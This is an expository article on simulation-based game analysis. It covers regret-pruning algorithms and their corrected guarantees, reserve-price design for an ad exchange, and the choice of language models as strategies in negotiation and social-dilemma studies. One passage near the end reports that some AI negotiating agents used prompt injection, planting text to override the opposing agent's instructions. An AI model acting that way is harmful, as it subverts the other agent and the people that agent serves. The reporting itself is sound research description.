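The 2020 paper stated that the pruned game kept the full guarantee: every true equilibrium has an estimated regret of at most 2ε, and every profile with an estimated regret of at most 2ε has a true regret of at most 4ε. Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022) showed in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* that the 4ε claim is false for the regret rule.

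Their counterexample has one player with a real choice, between a first strategy worth 2 and a second worth 1. The target error ε is 0.2. Suppose, for illustration, the first round gives estimates of 2.40 and 1.45, both within the error bound of 0.45. The estimated regret of the second strategy is 0.95, which is more than twice the bound, so the algorithm drops that strategy and its estimate stays at 1.45. The first strategy gets more runs, and its estimate settles at 1.8 with an error bound of 0.2.

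The estimated regret of the second strategy is now 1.8 − 1.45 = 0.35. That is below 2ε = 0.4, so the analyst lists this strategy as an approximate equilibrium. Its true regret is 1, above the guaranteed limit of 4ε = 0.8. No estimate went outside its error bound, so the failure probability δ does not account for this result. The dropped estimate kept its large early error while the other estimate changed, and the gap that had justified dropping it shrank.

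A weaker guarantee still holds. Every true pure equilibrium has an estimated regret of at most 2ε, and every exact pure equilibrium of the estimated game has a true regret of at most 2ε. In the example, the first strategy is the estimated game's only exact equilibrium, which is correct.

This guarantee is too weak for many purposes. The true game may have a pure equilibrium while the estimated game has only approximate ones. Even when an exact one exists, finding it can be computationally intractable, and an analyst who settles for an approximate one has no guarantee. According to Mishra and colleagues, dominance pruning has the same weakness for mixed equilibria. The sample counts in the table above are therefore for an algorithm whose guarantee is weaker than the 2020 paper claimed.

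### The repaired rules

The fix is to require a wider gap before dropping anything. If *e* is the error bound when the algorithm drops a utility, the estimated regret can shrink by at most *e* + ε by the end, because the best alternative may have been overestimated by up to *e* at the time of dropping and may be underestimated by up to ε at the end. The algorithm should therefore drop the utility only if the estimated regret exceeds both 2*e*, as before, and γ* + ε + *e*, where γ* is the largest estimated regret that the analyst wants to be able to accept. The final estimated regret must then exceed γ*. In the counterexample, with γ* = 2ε, this rule requires a gap of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.45 = 1.05. The observed gap is 0.95, so the algorithm keeps the second strategy and gives it more runs.

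PS-REG+ applies this idea with a separate error bound for each utility. It computes the smallest regret the bounds allow, taking the best alternative at its lowest plausible value and the current profile at its highest. It drops the utility if this minimum exceeds both zero and γ* + ε − *e*. Every true pure equilibrium then has an estimated regret of at most 2ε, and any pure profile whose estimated regret γ is at most γ* has a true regret of at most 2ε + γ. Setting γ* = 2ε restores the guarantee that the 2020 paper claimed for pure equilibria.

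PS-REG+ does not cover mixed equilibria, because the utility of a mixed strategy can include dropped entries that are far from their true values. PS-REG-M limits these errors by dropping a utility only if the minimum regret exceeds ε + *e*, which in the counterexample would take an estimated gap of 1.55. The error in any dropped utility is then at most half its final estimated regret, so an entry can have a large error only if its estimated regret is also large, and a near-equilibrium can give such an entry only a little weight.

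For pure equilibria, PS-REG-M gives the same guarantee as PS-REG+ with γ* = 2ε. True mixed equilibria have estimated regret of at most 4ε, and a mixed profile with estimated regret γ has true regret of at most 2ε + 1.5γ.

Mishra and colleagues compared these algorithms with the 2022 algorithm that drops only well-estimated utilities. They used random zero-sum games with 40 strategies per player, utilities between −2 and 2, and noise of up to 10 in either direction. At the smallest values of ε, PS-REG+ saved more than 50 per cent of the queries and PS-REG-M more than 40 per cent. Once ε fell below a certain point, the savings grew as it shrank further. This fits the paper's upper bound on queries, which guarantees savings for PS-REG+ with γ* = 2ε only on utilities with a regret above about 7ε. More utilities exceed that threshold when ε is small.

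The original regret rule used more queries than the algorithm without regret pruning, because the rule applied one error bound to all utilities. Giving each utility its own bound therefore mattered more than pruning by regret.

These savings compare runs with the same ε, but the same ε does not always give the same guarantee. To be sure of listing every mixed equilibrium with PS-REG-M, the analyst must accept an estimated regret of up to 4ε, and the proven limit on true regret is then 2ε + 6ε = 8ε, compared with 4ε without regret pruning. Halving ε to make up the difference would take two to four times as many queries, which is more than the pruning saves. An analyst who needs just one mixed equilibrium does not have this problem, since an exact equilibrium of the estimated game has a true regret of at most 2ε under either method.

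Fewer than one in a billion random zero-sum games of this size have a pure equilibrium, so the tests for pure equilibria measured how many runs a search uses when it will almost always find nothing. The savings could be larger or smaller in games that do have pure equilibria. They also depend on the distribution of the noise, which the group chose.

### Remaining difficulties

Reducing ε is not always worth the extra runs. Cousins and colleagues saw all the false equilibria disappear at a threshold value of ε in two GAMUT classes, Grab the Dollar and Dispersion. If the threshold is large, a few runs are enough to find the true equilibria. If it is tiny, a few runs are also enough, because the false equilibria have so little regret that they are nearly as good as the true ones. The full statistical method is worthwhile only when the threshold is between these extremes.

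More efficient sampling does not remove the jumps in the price of anarchy. Cousins and colleagues conclude that no estimator of the price of anarchy is guaranteed to converge, however many runs it uses.

All these algorithms also first list every profile, and they finish estimating the game before the search for its equilibria begins. Mishra and colleagues suggest building the sampling into the equilibrium solver, so that the solver's progress could determine which profiles to run next.

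Later researchers have tried other ways to reduce simulation. Gatchel and Wiedenbeck (2023), in *Learning Parameterized Families of Games*, considered analysts who study the same game under many settings, such as different market conditions. They trained one neural network to predict what a player gains by switching strategy. The network takes the settings as inputs, so runs made under one setting also help it predict gains under others. In their experiments, this was more accurate than existing approaches and used far less data. Liu, Liu and Luo (2025), in *Simulation-free PSRO*, found that game simulation takes up most of the running time of PSRO, the method that extends a list of strategies by training new ones. They proposed a variant that removes the simulations and works with a limited window of strategies.

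### Which method to use

Mishra and colleagues recommend PS-REG+ for analysts who want only pure equilibria and PS-REG-M for anyone else looking for equilibria. Analysts who want a complete list of mixed equilibria have a reason to depart from this advice, which is the difference between 4ε and 8ε. Regret pruning is unsuitable for estimating welfare or worst-case values, because these may depend on the utilities it leaves inaccurate.

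| Aim | Method | Guarantee, with probability 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| All pure equilibria | PS-REG+ with γ* = 2ε | Complete list, true regret at most 4ε |
| One pure equilibrium, if the estimated game has an exact one that can be computed | PS-REG+ with γ* = 0 | True regret at most 2ε |
| One mixed equilibrium | PS-REG-M | True regret at most 2ε + 1.5 × estimated regret |
| All mixed equilibria | Progressive sampling, dropping only well-estimated utilities | Complete list, true regret at most 4ε |
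| Welfare, worst-case values and other λ-Lipschitz properties | Progressive sampling, dropping only well-estimated utilities | Error at most λε |
| Any of these, from a fixed data set or with scarce random conditions | Global sampling with a variance-sensitive bound | As in the two rows above, with whatever ε the data allow |

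## Using the method on ad auctions and AI agents

An estimated game predicts how players will behave under one set of rules. Empirical mechanism design uses simulation to help the organiser of a market choose the rules. The designer searches over candidate sets of rules for the one that gives the organiser the best result, such as the highest revenue. To evaluate each candidate, the designer estimates the game it creates, finds the equilibria and records how well the organiser does in them.

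Vorobeychik and colleagues (2006) applied the idea to the supply-chain tournament of the Trading Agent Competition. Its organisers had changed the rules several times but failed to stop programs from buying up parts at the very start. The analysis compared five levels of storage cost, and none would have deterred the early buying without sacrificing profits, according to *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025). Wellman and colleagues point out that the early studies compared a fixed set of candidate rules. Greenwald's group added a search over a continuous range of rules and tested it on an advertising market.

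### The ad exchange

The study appeared in Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2020), *Empirical Mechanism Design*, and Areyan Viqueira's 2021 doctoral thesis, which Greenwald supervised, gives the details. Four advertising networks compete to show ads to web users, who are divided into eight market segments by gender, age and income, with two values for each. Each network has one campaign, which specifies a target group (such as young men), a number of ad views to deliver and a budget. A network earns very little for delivering a small part of those views and close to the full budget for delivering nearly all of them.

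The networks set their bids and spending limits in advance. When a user arrives, the exchange holds a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder shows the ad and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher. The reserve price is the least the exchange will accept, and each segment has its own. These eight prices are the rule the designer tunes to raise the exchange's revenue. They matter a great deal because there is little competition. On average, the four campaigns together need only 100 of the 500 ad views on offer, so a network will often have no rival for a user and pay the reserve price.

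Each network chooses between two bidding programs, which gives 16 strategy profiles. Both programs model the market beforehand to work out which campaign should get which users and at what price. One, Walrasian Equilibrium, looks for prices at which the networks have little reason to give up the users allotted to them. The other, Waterfall, simulates users arriving in a fixed order and serves the campaigns with the highest budget per view first.

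Almost all the data were simulated. A program generated the campaigns, the budgets and the individual users. Only the mix of users across the eight segments came from real statistics, taken from the web-traffic company Alexa.

### The search for reserve prices

Neither program bids more than its campaign's budget per view, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the search covers that range for each price. A grid with steps of 0.1 would have 11⁸ combinations, or about 214 million. Evaluating roughly 24,000 combinations in the experiments took about five days on four large machines. At that rate, the full grid would take more than a century.

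The group therefore used Bayesian optimisation. The computer fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the revenues measured so far. The model predicts the revenue of every untried combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The computer then evaluates the combination with the largest expected improvement over the best revenue so far, updates the model and repeats.

Areyan Viqueira first tried the search on a case with a known answer, a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best reserve price is 1/2, which gives an expected revenue of 5/12, compared with 1/3 without a reserve. The search came close to the best revenue after fewer evaluations than random guessing needed.

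In the ad exchange, each trial evaluated 100 combinations, the first ten of them random, and the results are averages over 30 trials. The search again found higher revenue than random guessing, but only after many evaluations. The thesis presents revenue only as curves, with no table of final values. The curves are plotted on a scale from about 0.23 to 0.40, a range of 0.17, while each measurement had an error bound of 0.02 or 0.03.

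The treatment of noise mattered less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. The group's refined version, which adjusted each measurement for the small chance that the true value lies outside the error bound, did no better than a simple version that used each estimate without adjustment. A textbook version, which treats the error bound as ordinary random noise, did worse because it re-evaluated prices it had already tried.

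### Which equilibrium the revenue refers to

A game can have several equilibria with different revenues, and the designer cannot know which one the bidders will reach. Areyan Viqueira scores each set of reserve prices by the lowest revenue at any equilibrium. He does not use Nash equilibria for this, because pure ones may not exist and mixed ones are hard to compute.

He instead uses a looser notion, based on a graph with a dot for every strategy profile. An arrow runs from one profile to another wherever a single player could make that switch without losing utility. A strongly connected component is a largest possible group of profiles in which a path of arrows leads from each profile to every other, and he treats every such component as an equilibrium. Components are quick to find, and they survive estimation error much as approximate Nash equilibria do.

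However, these equilibria do not rule out any outcome when used to predict behaviour. In the thesis's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. All the arrows lead towards mutual defection and none leads back, so each of the four profiles is a component by itself. Mutual cooperation therefore counts as an equilibrium, although either player could gain 2 by defecting.

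Every profile belongs to exactly one component, so the lowest revenue at any "equilibrium" is the lowest revenue at any profile, a fact Areyan Viqueira uses in a proof. The equilibrium step therefore has no effect on the score. Suppose one set of prices brings in 0.40 at the only profile where bidders would stay, but 0.25 at a profile they would soon leave, and another set brings in 0.30 everywhere. The method selects the second set, even though the first would bring in 0.10 more at the profile where bidders would stay.

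The guarantee still gives a useful floor on revenue. If the revenue estimates are within ε, no combination of the two bidding programs, pure or mixed, brings in less than the score minus ε. If the designer fully evaluates every rule on a finite list, the winner's true floor is within 2ε of the best available. The search over eight continuous prices has no such guarantee because it might never try the best combination of prices. The 10 per cent chance of missing the error bound also applies to each evaluation separately, not to the choice of the best of 100. Dividing the 10 per cent among the 100 evaluations, with fresh runs for each, would fix this second problem but require about 60 per cent more runs per profile.

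Areyan Viqueira says he chose components mainly to demonstrate the whole procedure, which would also work with other notions of equilibrium. Pure Nash equilibria would have been practical in this experiment. The four networks draw their campaigns in the same way, so they are interchangeable, and with only two programs a pure equilibrium must exist. If all four start on Waterfall and one network at a time switches as long as switching raises its payoff, the process ends when no network on either program can gain by changing. The designer could list the profiles with an estimated regret of at most 2ε, which include every true pure equilibrium, and take the lowest revenue among them.

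The floor also depends on the two programs. A network that bids in some third way could push revenue below it.

### AI models as strategies

Greenwald and Areyan Viqueira spent a year at a research institute in Tokyo, where he helped develop an international competition for automated negotiators. There is little record of Greenwald's views on language-model agents, cooperation among them, or their risks.

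The method itself carries over easily, because a company that sends an AI agent to negotiate must first choose a model. That choice can serve as a strategy in a meta-game. Suppose a buyer and a seller each choose one of five models. There are 25 pairings and 50 utilities. With 600 simulated negotiations per pairing and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound gives

ε = *c* × √(ln(2 × 50/0.05)/(2 × 600)) ≈ 0.08*c*

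where *c* is the range of the utilities. If utility is a side's share of the gains from trade, every average in the table is within about 8 percentage points of its true value. At an exact equilibrium of the table, neither company could gain more than about 16 points by switching to another of the five models.

These 15,000 negotiations match the size of a Yale study, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). Five leading models bargained in a round-robin tournament, with each side's value for the item hidden from the other. The successful models used a sequence of offers to charge more to buyers willing to pay more. Each pairing has 600 runs only if every model plays both roles against every model, including itself. Without self-play, there would be 20 pairings with 750 runs each, and the error would fall to 0.07, but the table would lack the entries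 needed to check whether a company should switch to its opponent's model.

Those entries can differ a lot from the rest. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 1,440 negotiations between models from different companies, with 240 for each assignment of roles. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 obtained 54.7 per cent of the gains as a buyer against the other two models, but only 37.9 per cent as a buyer against itself. Google's Gemini-3-Pro split the gains almost evenly with itself but obtained 66.7 per cent as a buyer against the others. A ranking based on self-play would have missed Gemini-3-Pro's advantage.

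Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, explicitly treat the choice of model as a meta-game. They ran ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters against one another in five classic games, 300 times per match-up. The best model varied from game to game, and size was a poor predictor of performance. In Chicken, where two players each decide whether to dare or give way and both lose badly if both dare, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite dared in 96 per cent of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never dared.

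The model with the highest average score can therefore be the wrong choice. In Chicken, the 3-billion version had the highest average, 87.5 out of 100, and the 8-billion version had the lowest, 69.6. But it is not an equilibrium for both sides to deploy the 3-billion version, because either could gain by switching to the 8-billion one, which would dare against an opponent that always gives way.

### Choosing rules for AI agents

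*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two uses of the method. It tests six models in four social dilemmas, which are games where everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. It then compares additional rules meant to encourage cooperation. One rule has the players meet repeatedly, another lets them hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public, and a third lets them agree on payments that depend on what each player does.

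The researchers then simulated a population of users who gradually switch to the models that earn more. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Added rule | Average over all match-ups | After users have switched models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

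When users move to better-earning models, cooperation rises close to the maximum if a rule has been added, but without one the little cooperation there is disappears. These results depend on starting with an equal share of users for each model. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these rules, but note that universal defection remains one too. A designer who scored rules by their worst equilibrium, as in the ad study, would see no benefit in any of them.

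The number of runs is also very small. The next table applies Hoeffding's bound with δ = 0.05 to each study's sample size.

| Study | Models | Runs per pairing | Error, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 5 | 600 | 0.08 |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | 3 | 240 | 0.11 |
| Mammadli and colleagues | 10 | 300 | 0.12 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 6 | 3 | More than 1 |

With three runs, the bound exceeds the whole range, so it guarantees nothing about any single entry. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that individual combinations may not be statistically significant and rely on totals over many of them. That is reasonable for the averages, but the simulated switching uses the individual entries, so their errors affect it more. Mammadli and colleagues found that about 150 runs were enough to detect most of the detectable differences between models, which is easier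 than bounding the error in every entry at once.

### From the simulator to deployment

Models change more quickly than bidding programs did. In the social dilemmas without added rules, the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models almost always defected. An analyst can handle this by defining each strategy as a fixed model version and adding each new version as a new strategy. In the five-model illustration, a sixth model adds 11 pairings, or 6,600 runs, and the error stays at about 0.08. Checking whether an existing pure equilibrium still holds takes only two of those pairings, in which the new model replaces each side in turn. If a provider changes one of the five models without changing its name, the analyst has to rerun the nine pairings in the five-model game that involve it.

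Instructions are harder to handle because each prompt is another strategy. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes some tactics in these negotiations that had no human counterpart, such as prompt injection, in which one agent plants text meant to override the other's instructions. Testing ten prompts on each of five models would require 2,500 pairings, or 1.5 million negotiations at 600 runs per pairing.

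One solution is to draw prompts at random and treat the draw as part of the game's randomness, so that the strategy becomes "this model with a typical prompt". *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), an EGTA study of pricing algorithms, similarly builds its table from a sample of strategies. Another solution is to extend the list step by step with the best replies found. Neither puts an upper limit on what a company could gain from an untried prompt. There is some evidence that the prompt matters less than the choice of model. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books, and the company re-ran each market dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did.

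The same experiment shows how hard it can be to measure utility. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Anthropic could measure the mismatch because the participants had also ranked the books themselves, and other analysts can collect such rankings. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (2024) offers a way to design rules from observed actions when people never report their preferences.

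Rare disasters are a worse problem. Mammadli and colleagues warn that expected gain leaves out catastrophic losses, penalties and damage to reputation, and suggest letting users set how much weight risk gets. An analyst could include such losses in the utilities, but this widens the range of the utilities. If the worst loss is 100 times the ordinary range, the error from 600 runs grows from 0.08 times the ordinary range to about 8 times, and the guarantee is useless for everyday decisions.

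A simulator may differ from the real market even when its averages are estimated perfectly. If its true averages are off by at most η, every entry in the table is within ε + η of its value in deployment, and an exact equilibrium of the table has regret of at most 2(ε + η) in the real market. With ε = 0.08 and η = 0.05, this limit is 0.26. A hundred times as many runs would reduce ε to 0.008, but the limit would still be about 0.12.

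Estimating η requires evidence from outside the simulator. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents made 186 deals over employees' real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total. Even if all 186 had been independent observations of a single pairing, Hoeffding's bound would let us estimate that pairing's average only to within 10% of its range.

Analysts can also vary the simulator to see which conclusions still hold. *GENSTRAT* (2026) replaces the usual fixed games with many computer-generated ones, because results on a few classic games may not carry over to real markets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +2.86 in one of the generated games and −0.35 in another. Analysts also need to vary the information agents have about their opponents. Za, Panos and Cuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and found that a model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of itself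 if it had reason to expect the stranger's choices to match its own. A simulator that reveals the opponent's identity could therefore produce more cooperation than a market with anonymous agents.
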